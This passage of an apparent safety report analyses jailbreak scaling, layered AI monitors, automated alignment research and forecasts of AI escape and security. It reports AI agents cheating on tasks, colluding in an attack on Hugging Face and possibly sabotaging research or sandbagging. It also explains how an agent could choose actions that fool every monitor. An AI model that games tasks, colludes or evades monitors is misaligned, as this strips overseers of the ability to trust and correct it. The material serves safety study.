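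Canale also warns against extrapolating from small models. Suppose that 99 of every 100 units of safety work on a small model go to a problem whose workload grows as the square root of model size, and one unit goes to a problem whose workload grows as size to the power of 1.5. In a model 100 times larger, the two problems need about the same amount of work. In a model 10,000 times larger, the second needs about 100 times as much as the first. Someone who measured only small models would wrongly conclude that larger models need less safety work relative to their size.

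More effort also doesn't help much if developers don't know what to look for. In a pilot study, Canale planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) in models of five sizes. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor when the trigger was known, but it remained after general safety training at four of the five sizes. This is one preprint on open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

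Other work suggests that the benefit of size depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed half the time. Increasing model size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised that amount 20-fold for a heavily optimised attack, but only 2.8-fold for one that reuses ready-made templates. Part of each increase arises because a larger model takes more computation to run. A sensible attacker would try the template attack first because it needs less computation, so the 2.8-fold increase is probably closer to the real gain in protection.

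Further training can also make a model easier to attack, even when its size stays the same. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared successive training stages of one 8-billion-parameter model. The low-effort attack succeeded within ten tries 50% of the time after the first stage of instruction training, 67% after the second and 90% after the third.

Defenders can also use more computing power while a model is running. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two OpenAI models reason for longer before answering. Attack success fell in many cases, often towards zero, without any adversarial training, though there were important exceptions. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but also found that longer reasoning made models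 easier to attack if the attacker could read it. A developer can hide the reasoning from users and still show it to its monitors, but Wu and colleagues also describe attacks that extract hidden reasoning. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, so it seems unlikely to protect a poorly defended one.

### When the attackers are AI models

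Attackers can use AI models to find jailbreaks, and those models are improving too. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. It measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. More capable models were better attackers and harder targets, and an attack's success depended mainly on the gap in capability between attacker and target.

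The researchers' median curve makes it possible to work out what happens when one or both sides improve.

| Attacker's benchmark score | Target's benchmark score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |

As with Elo, equal progress leaves the odds unchanged. The third row matters for models already in use, because each new open-weight model gives attackers a better tool while the older models that companies still run stay the same. The newest closed models have an advantage, since the open-weight models available to attackers are usually some months behind them.

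Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human attackers will become less effective once models surpass human ability. That may be true of the four attack methods they tested, but people keep learning and reuse what they discover. AISI's experts have so far broken every system they tried.

Ability accounted for 83% of the variation between targets, far more than in the competition data, but only after the researchers excluded four early Llama models. These were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of how Meta trained them for safety. Later Llama models followed the general trend. The curve therefore seems to describe models whose developers put a typical amount of effort into defence.

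### What the formulas leave out

These success rates could be higher or lower than those in a real laboratory, and there is no good way to tell which. In Wargames, another AI model narrates the story and decides whether the escape succeeded, but a laboratory may never find out that an agent sabotaged an experiment. Engels and colleagues also had to instruct models to misbehave, and a model with its own reasons for deceiving people might behave differently.

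A single number for general ability also doesn't capture abrupt changes in particular skills. On OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly four times as high as its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and a Chatbot Arena rating wouldn't have predicted that. A monitor that relies on written reasoning could keep pace in general ability and still lose most of its evidence in one model generation.

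Other omitted factors favour defenders. A laboratory can change the game by restricting what an agent may access, requiring work in a form that is easy to check, and giving the overseer more time or information than the agent has. A change that raises the overseer's chance of winning from 9% to 50% is equivalent to a gain of 400 Elo points. Laboratories can probably gain more from such changes than from waiting for a better monitor.

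Retries also help some adversaries more than others. An overseer that wins 91% of single games wins ten in a row only 39% of the time. Someone attacking a public chatbot can fail nine times, open a new account and succeed on the tenth attempt. An agent that tries to sabotage research benefits less from retries, because its first failure gives the laboratory evidence against it. That evidence helps only if staff act on it, and OpenAI's staff let the agents carry on after the alarm of 27 June.

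### The arithmetic of layers

Developers usually combine several safeguards. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, together they miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases.

Independent safety layers are hard to build. The nuclear industry requires them, but *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes how the tsunami at Fukushima disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries at once.

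Two monitors can miss the same harmful actions because some actions are harder to recognise than others. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmful actions, 100 of them well disguised. Each monitor misses 82% of the disguised actions and 2% of the rest, which is 100 misses in total, or 10%. Even if the monitors' errors are independent within each group, both miss about 67 of the disguised actions (100 × 0.82²) and fewer than one of the others. Together they miss almost 7% of the harmful actions, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all 1,000.

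*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this effect on 560 agent actions that safeguards should block. It compared AI monitors with a filter that applies fixed rules to an action's text.

| Combination | Misses alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI monitors | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule-based filter and an AI monitor | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

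The second AI monitor only halved the misses, while the rule-based filter cut them by almost nine tenths despite being less accurate on its own. Using a monitor from another company brought little or no improvement in the cases where Yang had reliable records of which model had answered. Switching companies may therefore not be enough to remove the blind spots that AISI suspects in monitors from one model family.

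A better score for one layer doesn't necessarily improve overall protection, either. Yang added rules that cut the filter's misses by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three AI monitors had missed. Developers who report each safeguard's performance separately could therefore show steady progress while the combined protection stays the same.

Programs show a similar pattern. Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes replications of their experiment with AI-written code. In one, a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

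Yang's rule-based filter is not a general solution. It missed 53% of harmful actions in an area its rules weren't written for, even though nobody in the study was trying to evade it. An agent that knew the rules could choose actions they don't cover. *Safety Cases* (2024) also raises the possibility that an agent finds one strategy that fools all of its AI monitors, or that the monitors cooperate with it.

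Average miss rates are misleading when an agent can choose its actions. In the example with 1,000 actions, two monitors that each miss 10% together miss almost 7%. If the agent learns which actions are hard to recognise and attempts only those, 67% of its attempts get past both monitors, although neither monitor has become worse. More capable agents will probably be better at finding such actions. Laboratories therefore need to test their layers together, against an adversary that knows how they work, and to include some layers that don't depend on recognising harm. For example, an agent without permission to change the training code can't do so directly, however well it disguises the attempt.

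## Forecasts of how long safe AI-assisted research remains possible

Even well-layered safeguards are sufficient only up to some level of model capability. How soon models reach that level depends on how far below it they are now, how fast they improve, and how fast people can raise it by strengthening the safeguards. Researchers have measured only how fast models improve with any precision. Forecasters estimate the other two factors from argument, small surveys and guesswork.

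### The argument for a sweet spot

In a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up work on AI capabilities. In the other, safe access to more capable AI speeds up work on making the next models safe. If AI does the work in the first loop while the second still depends on a small number of human researchers, he thinks the humans will probably run out of time. He therefore wants AI to do much of the alignment research, meaning research on getting AI systems to act as people intend.

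He calls it a "sweet spot" when the AI can't do catastrophic harm, even through the research it hands over, but people still get a great deal of good work out of it. This is essentially the window for safe AI-assisted research.

One reason to expect such a period is that Carlsmith thinks an AI able to take control away from people could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts, partly because it would eventually have to solve the same problem for itself. If so, somebody will probably have an AI that good before any loss of control. This doesn't show that anybody can use it safely, because the AI might sabotage the research or deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging).

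Carlsmith's intermediate goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at the level of top human experts. Building one can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because a safe superintelligence would itself be one. So if people could solve the whole alignment problem unaided, they could also solve it by building an alignment MVP first. Researchers could still review its work as it appears and intervene when they find a problem.

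The argument includes no estimate of how long the sweet spot lasts, and it would hold equally well for a month or five years.

### Objections to the plan

Safety research may need the same abilities that make an AI dangerous. It involves human psychology, game theory and computer security, and an AI that is good at designing tests for deception presumably knows a lot about how to deceive. Some people also expect any AI that can do serious science to have long-term aims of its own and to hide them, which researchers call scheming.

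Carlsmith replies that the training data of leading models already covers these subjects, so using the models for alignment research adds little risk. He also doubts that the work requires an AI with long-term aims, since research may serve a distant goal even if each AI carries out only a limited task, such as running one experiment. This second reply works best if developers keep the tasks small, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks to agents.

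Another of his reasons for optimism is now weaker. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and he expected that if AI capable of top-level research arrived soon, it would have a similar architecture and reason in writing in much the same way. GPT-6 Astra has a looped architecture and much greater control over its written reasoning, so that similarity is harder to assume. These differences don't show that Astra is scheming, but researchers can rely less on what they learned from the models of 2025.

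A second difficulty is checking the results. Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people evaluate them:

- Some research aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Anyone can see whether the number went up.
- Ordinary science produces experiments and explanations that others can test. People have a good record of evaluating it, and much alignment research is of this kind.
- Conceptual research offers no experiment or proof that would settle the matter in time. An example is an overall plan for keeping a superintelligence safe. People can only think and argue about it, and they often fail to agree.

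He proposes automating the experimental work first, doing an enormous amount of it, and using the results to get better at checking the conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialties can reach the right results with the model's help. If a checking method works in tests like this, where the answers are known, researchers have more reason to trust it on questions nobody has answered.

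The approach is sensible, but trust earned in physics may not carry over to questions about superintelligence. Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are harder to run in subjects like philosophy and forecasting, where the right answer is often unavailable. The experiments also rely on the model trying to help. Peer review in physics or biology has rarely faced deliberate sabotage, and a scheming model could behave well in exactly the cases researchers can check.

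*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan that begins with building agents for experimental alignment work and confirming that they aren't scheming, which the paper defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. An agent that isn't scheming could still cheat on individual tasks to get a good score, as many agents did in 2026, so its results would still need checking.

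Capabilities research may also be easier to automate than alignment research. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but must rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment. A developer can also repeat a failed training run, but might not get a second chance after relying on a faulty safety argument. The commenter concludes that no amount of work on automating alignment research can remove this risk.

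Carlsmith agrees that mistakes in safety research can do more harm. He is somewhat reassured that cheating and flattery by models also slow capabilities research, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve these problems. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly suggests that poor alignment could become the bottleneck in automating software work. But companies have this incentive only for faults that hurt their business. An agent that writes excellent product code but slightly weakens a safety test wouldn't reduce revenue, at least for a while.

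Another problem is that competitors may not wait while a careful developer does its safety research. Carlsmith has only a partial answer to this. Automated safety research could keep up with automated capabilities research better than people can, so developers would need to hold back less, but they would still need to hold back. He considers it extremely dangerous to attempt the work in a hurry while capabilities are exploding.

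He recommends the plan largely because he sees no better alternative. He wouldn't count on the problem being easy or progress being slow, and nobody controls either. He also wouldn't count on governments agreeing to a long global pause, or on scientists learning to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, which would provide researchers who work fast and have human values.

### Research that AI already does

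Models are now useful enough for the window to have opened, at least for some kinds of work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR's use of agents to investigate the Hugging Face breach is a more direct example of AI doing safety work.

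The agents still depend heavily on people. A person intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Writing research code was the largest category in January, and by August technical help and monitoring of training runs had also grown noticeably. Safety researchers need this help as much as other researchers do, but people still do most of the conceptual work.

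That may be changing. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", the ability to judge which research ideas are promising, in preliminary results from P-Zero Research. Those results cover tasks with verifiable answers. By contrast, METR's own researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Together, these findings fit Carlsmith's expectation that AI would become good at checkable research first.

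When researchers step in to help an agent finish a task, they also get a chance to notice whether it is doing something wrong. As agents need less help, researchers will save time but will look at the work less often, unless they deliberately keep checking it.

### A simple model of the time left

A small calculation shows how the speeds of capabilities and safeguards combine. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

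Suppose a laboratory's agents can do tasks that take a person one working week, and that its oversight would still be sufficient for agents that can do tasks of 16 working weeks. Capability can then double four times before it reaches the safeguard ceiling, because 2⁴ = 16. Call this distance *G*, measured in doublings. If capability doubles every *d* months, it uses up 1/*d* of a doubling each month. If better safeguards raise the ceiling by *s* doublings a month, the distance shrinks by the difference between the two rates, and the time left in months is

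*G* / (1/*d* − *s*)

The table uses *G* = 4 and *d* = 4.

| What happens to the ceiling | *s* | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| It falls, because models become harder to oversee | −0.05 | about 13 months |
| It stays where it is | 0 | 16 months |
| It doubles every eight months | 0.125 | 32 months |
| It doubles every four months or faster | 0.25 or more | the window never closes |

If safeguards improve half as fast as capabilities, AI-assisted research stays safe for twice as long as it would if safeguards didn't improve at all, even though safeguards keep falling proportionally further behind. Slower progress on safeguards therefore doesn't by itself show that AI-assisted research is about to become unsafe.

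When the two rates are close, a small change in either can change the result a lot. With *s* at 0.125, a capability doubling time of 3.6 months leaves about 26 months, four months leaves 32, and six months leaves 96. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the window would last about 11 years. The 196-day figure includes the slower growth of earlier years, so 11 years is probably too long, but it shows how much the result can change with the capability doubling time, which people have measured.

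In the model, a pause in capabilities work also extends the window. Suppose *s* is 0.125, and the developer stops improving capabilities for three months but continues its safeguard work. The ceiling rises by 0.375 doublings during the pause. Once capabilities start growing again, the gap closes by 0.125 doublings a month, so the extra distance takes another three months to close. The pause therefore extends the window by six months, from 32 to 38. If safeguard work stops as well, the pause adds only three months.

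A one-off improvement can matter just as much. If a laboratory doubled the ceiling, for example by removing an agent's access to systems it doesn't need, it would gain four months with *s* at zero and eight months with *s* at 0.125. Laboratories can make some such changes quickly, without waiting for a scientific advance in monitoring.

The formula assumes constant speeds, although AI is already speeding up AI research. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, four doublings would take just under 14 months instead of 16. The formula also assumes a single ceiling, although the ceiling varies by use.

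Much of the window's benefit may come shortly before the work becomes unsafe, because models near the ceiling can do the most research. A laboratory that waits for better models might get more done per month, but it would have less margin for error if it had overestimated *G*.

### Which inputs anyone has measured

Researchers have measured only one of the three inputs, *d*. But the published figures range from about 3.6 to eight months across different tasks and periods, and METR's time horizon doesn't directly measure how hard a model is to contain.

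Tests of jailbreak resistance can't supply a value for *s*, because they don't measure the level of capability at which people can no longer supervise a research agent. The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours in AISI's tests amounts to about 5.4 doublings in six months, or 0.9 a month, and an *s* that high would keep the window open forever. For oversight that relies on reading a model's reasoning, recent measurements suggest a negative *s*, since the newest models reveal less than their predecessors. Nobody has converted those measurements into doublings of a ceiling, so the 0.125 and the −0.05 above are both guesses.

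*G* is also a guess. It was already below zero for OpenAI's cyber tests in July 2026. OpenAI has since tightened its containment, which must have raised the ceiling, but by an unknown amount.

A laboratory can't test its oversight on models that don't exist yet, but it could roughly estimate its safety margin by weakening the oversight of current models. If a monitor two generations older than the agent still catches nearly all its attempts at sabotage, the laboratory probably has some margin left. If even the newest monitor misses a fifth of them, the laboratory may have none. The estimate would assume that later models fail in similar ways, and a sudden change like the one in Astra's control over its reasoning would make it too optimistic.

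### When AI might automate AI research

There are many more forecasts of when AI will take over AI research than of when safeguards will stop working. The former help estimate when AI would be most useful for safety research, which is also when capabilities might start to grow much faster.

OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that this system, unlike the AI intern OpenAI says it already has, could set its own research questions. OpenAI has a commercial interest in sounding ambitious, but it also knows more about its progress than outsiders do.

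The AI Futures Project forecasts a different milestone, the Automated Coder. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. By August the group had moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

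One of the group's methods extrapolates from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates this at 2, assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and expects an Automated Coder when uplift reaches 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

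The starting value is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 4 in April 2026, and the AI Futures Project derives a doubling time of about three and a half months from the company's surveys. With those figures, the milestone would arrive around mid-2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound is 1.04, from a METR study. With that value and a five-month doubling time, the milestone would arrive in spring 2030. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. METR thinks its study underestimated the effect, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

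The group is somewhat encouraged that extrapolations of coding uplift, revenue and METR's time horizon gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters chose each method's parameters themselves. They say they tried not to look at the results first, but admit that their existing views may have influenced their choices. Halstead lowered the model's odds of an Automated Coder to 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, because the model's figures seemed overconfident to him.

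These forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows. The pauses of 2026 show that they sometimes don't, so the actual dates should be somewhat later.

The length of the window depends even more on how fast capabilities grow after that milestone. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. The group found that progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace. After adjusting for slower growth in computing power and staff, it put the transition from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August, the group had raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%.

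Other forecasters put the dates later or describe them more cautiously. In September 2026, Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers in which some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

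| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (median, April 2026) |
| Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| Paper reported by Exame | Automation of months-long research projects | mid-2028 (tentative) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (median) |

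Much of the gap comes from the forecasts using different milestones. A person could consistently expect AI to replace software engineers in 2028 but not to match professionals in every office job until decades later. An AI could become too capable to oversee in a laboratory long before it outperforms every lawyer and accountant, so the institute's panel is not predicting that safe AI-assisted research will last until 2050. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

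If Kokotajlo's median is right, AI will be able to do nearly all the coding for safety experiments about a year and a half after December 2026. He expected superintelligence to follow around one year later, while Lifland expected it to take around two. Even with two years, safety researchers would have highly capable assistants only briefly before AI became far more capable than anything people have learned to oversee.

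### Forecasts of security

Few people have published dated forecasts of AI safeguards. The most detailed is Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*. Dean predicts how well a fictional leading American company would protect its model weights, using an extended version of RAND's five security levels. A company reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching type of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. Dean's figures follow the branch of *AI 2027* in which companies and countries race each other.

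He also forecast how good the company's best AI would be at hacking and how likely it would be to defeat the company's control if it tried. His measure of hacking ability, the "hacking horizon", is the time that a team of five top professionals would need for tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate.

| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for model weights | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
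| Hacking horizon | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| AI could run unmonitored work on the company's computers | under 1% | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| AI could copy itself to outside computers | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

In this forecast, security reaches the highest level, yet people still become much more likely to lose control of the AI. This is partly because its hacking horizon grows so quickly. The horizon grows sixfold in 2026, doubling about every four and a half months, and 40,000-fold in 2027, once AI automates AI research. Defences that would stop a foreign intelligence agency may also fail against the AI because it can look for mistakes in them from inside the data centre, and by then it may be writing most of the security code, where it could plant backdoors.

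Dean's numbers are informed guesses. He polled security specialists at two workshops, one with 27 respondents and one with about ten. Of the 27, 78% agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American company's weights before 2030, and 63% thought no company would reach the highest security level without legal pressure and government help. The smaller group put the chance that a computing cluster the size of OpenAI's Stargate would reach that level before 2028 at 41.5%. Dean raised that estimate because his scenario includes faster AI progress and a government that makes security a top priority.

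So far, security seems to be behind the schedule in *AI 2027*, which had the leading company at SL3, protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, during 2026. The AI Futures Project judged in August that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't deserve that rating, because they weren't yet secure against their own AI agents. RAND's security levels don't clearly cover such agents, and the project acknowledges that security might look better if only protection of the model weights counted. Capabilities were also behind the scenario, so the comparison doesn't show whether security or capabilities had fallen further behind.

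It also seems doubtful that a company could go from SL3 to SL5 in a year, as the scenario requires. An automated summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives five years of research and development as a possible figure. That is weak evidence by itself, but most of Dean's 27 respondents also rejected the idea that a government could reach SL5 in less than six months, even by spending over $100 billion. If five years is closer to the truth, the highest level of security would arrive after nearly every forecast date for automated research, except the slower panel's.

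Dean's forecast covers theft and escape, but not how well monitors will detect subtle sabotage of research. AI-assisted safety research depends on that detection more than on any other safeguard.

### Expert judgements of the gap

Few forecasts of safeguards exist, so people who work on safeguards have mostly offered overall judgements. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who does alignment research, gave his in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026). The graphs show his intuitions, not data. He thinks that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the stakes, which rise because people entrust more capable models with more important work.

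Astra's better behaviour in many tests doesn't show whether it is safe enough to do unsupervised research. A model that misbehaves half as often may still do more expected damage if people give it access to ten times as much.

Barak doesn't think alignment is good enough yet to hand the remaining problems to an automated alignment researcher. He thinks the field needs many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and groups of agents, rather than one clever idea that an AI could supply. He says AI can help with these experiments but won't be a "magic bullet". He also argues that developers shouldn't wait for AI to solve the problem, because they will meanwhile keep using AI for higher-stakes work, including capabilities research.

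In March, he argued that people can no longer supervise everything models do, but that alignment can still improve because models show little scheming or collusion and can therefore monitor one another. This was his most hopeful point, and it has since become less secure. In July, OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face partly to help one another. They discussed it openly in writing, so another model could have caught them, and that part of his argument still holds. But agents willing to help one another break rules can't safely monitor one another without further checks.

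OpenAI, which has the most explicit timetable of any developer for building an automated researcher, also doesn't promise that safeguards will be ready in time. It hopes that such a system could do alignment research, but wrote in September that it "cannot assume" that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and AISI also judged that protections were insufficient or had fallen behind in some respects. These judgements come from different positions but partly rest on the same evidence, so they aren't independent confirmations.

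People who expect capabilities to improve more slowly have more reason for optimism. Naam thinks models are advancing more slowly in real research than METR's chart suggests, and even the AI Futures Project expects growth in training compute and research staff to slow. In the simple model, slower capability growth lengthens the window a great deal if safeguards keep improving at the same rate. But safety researchers also need computing power for experiments and capable models to help them, so a shortage of either could slow safeguards as well as capabilities.

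Others want developers to slow capability gains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for outside evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. In the illustration with *s* at 0.125, a year without capability gains would add two years to the window, provided that safeguard work continued at full speed. Barak considers a pause impractical and doubts that governments would use the time well.

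Evidence from OpenAI suggests that a restriction has to be broad to gain that time. In August, the company limited work on Astra to its more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers shifted about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. Those models were less capable, so the restriction may still have reduced the immediate danger. But total training hardly slowed, and the restriction did not require researchers to use the freed computing power for safeguards.
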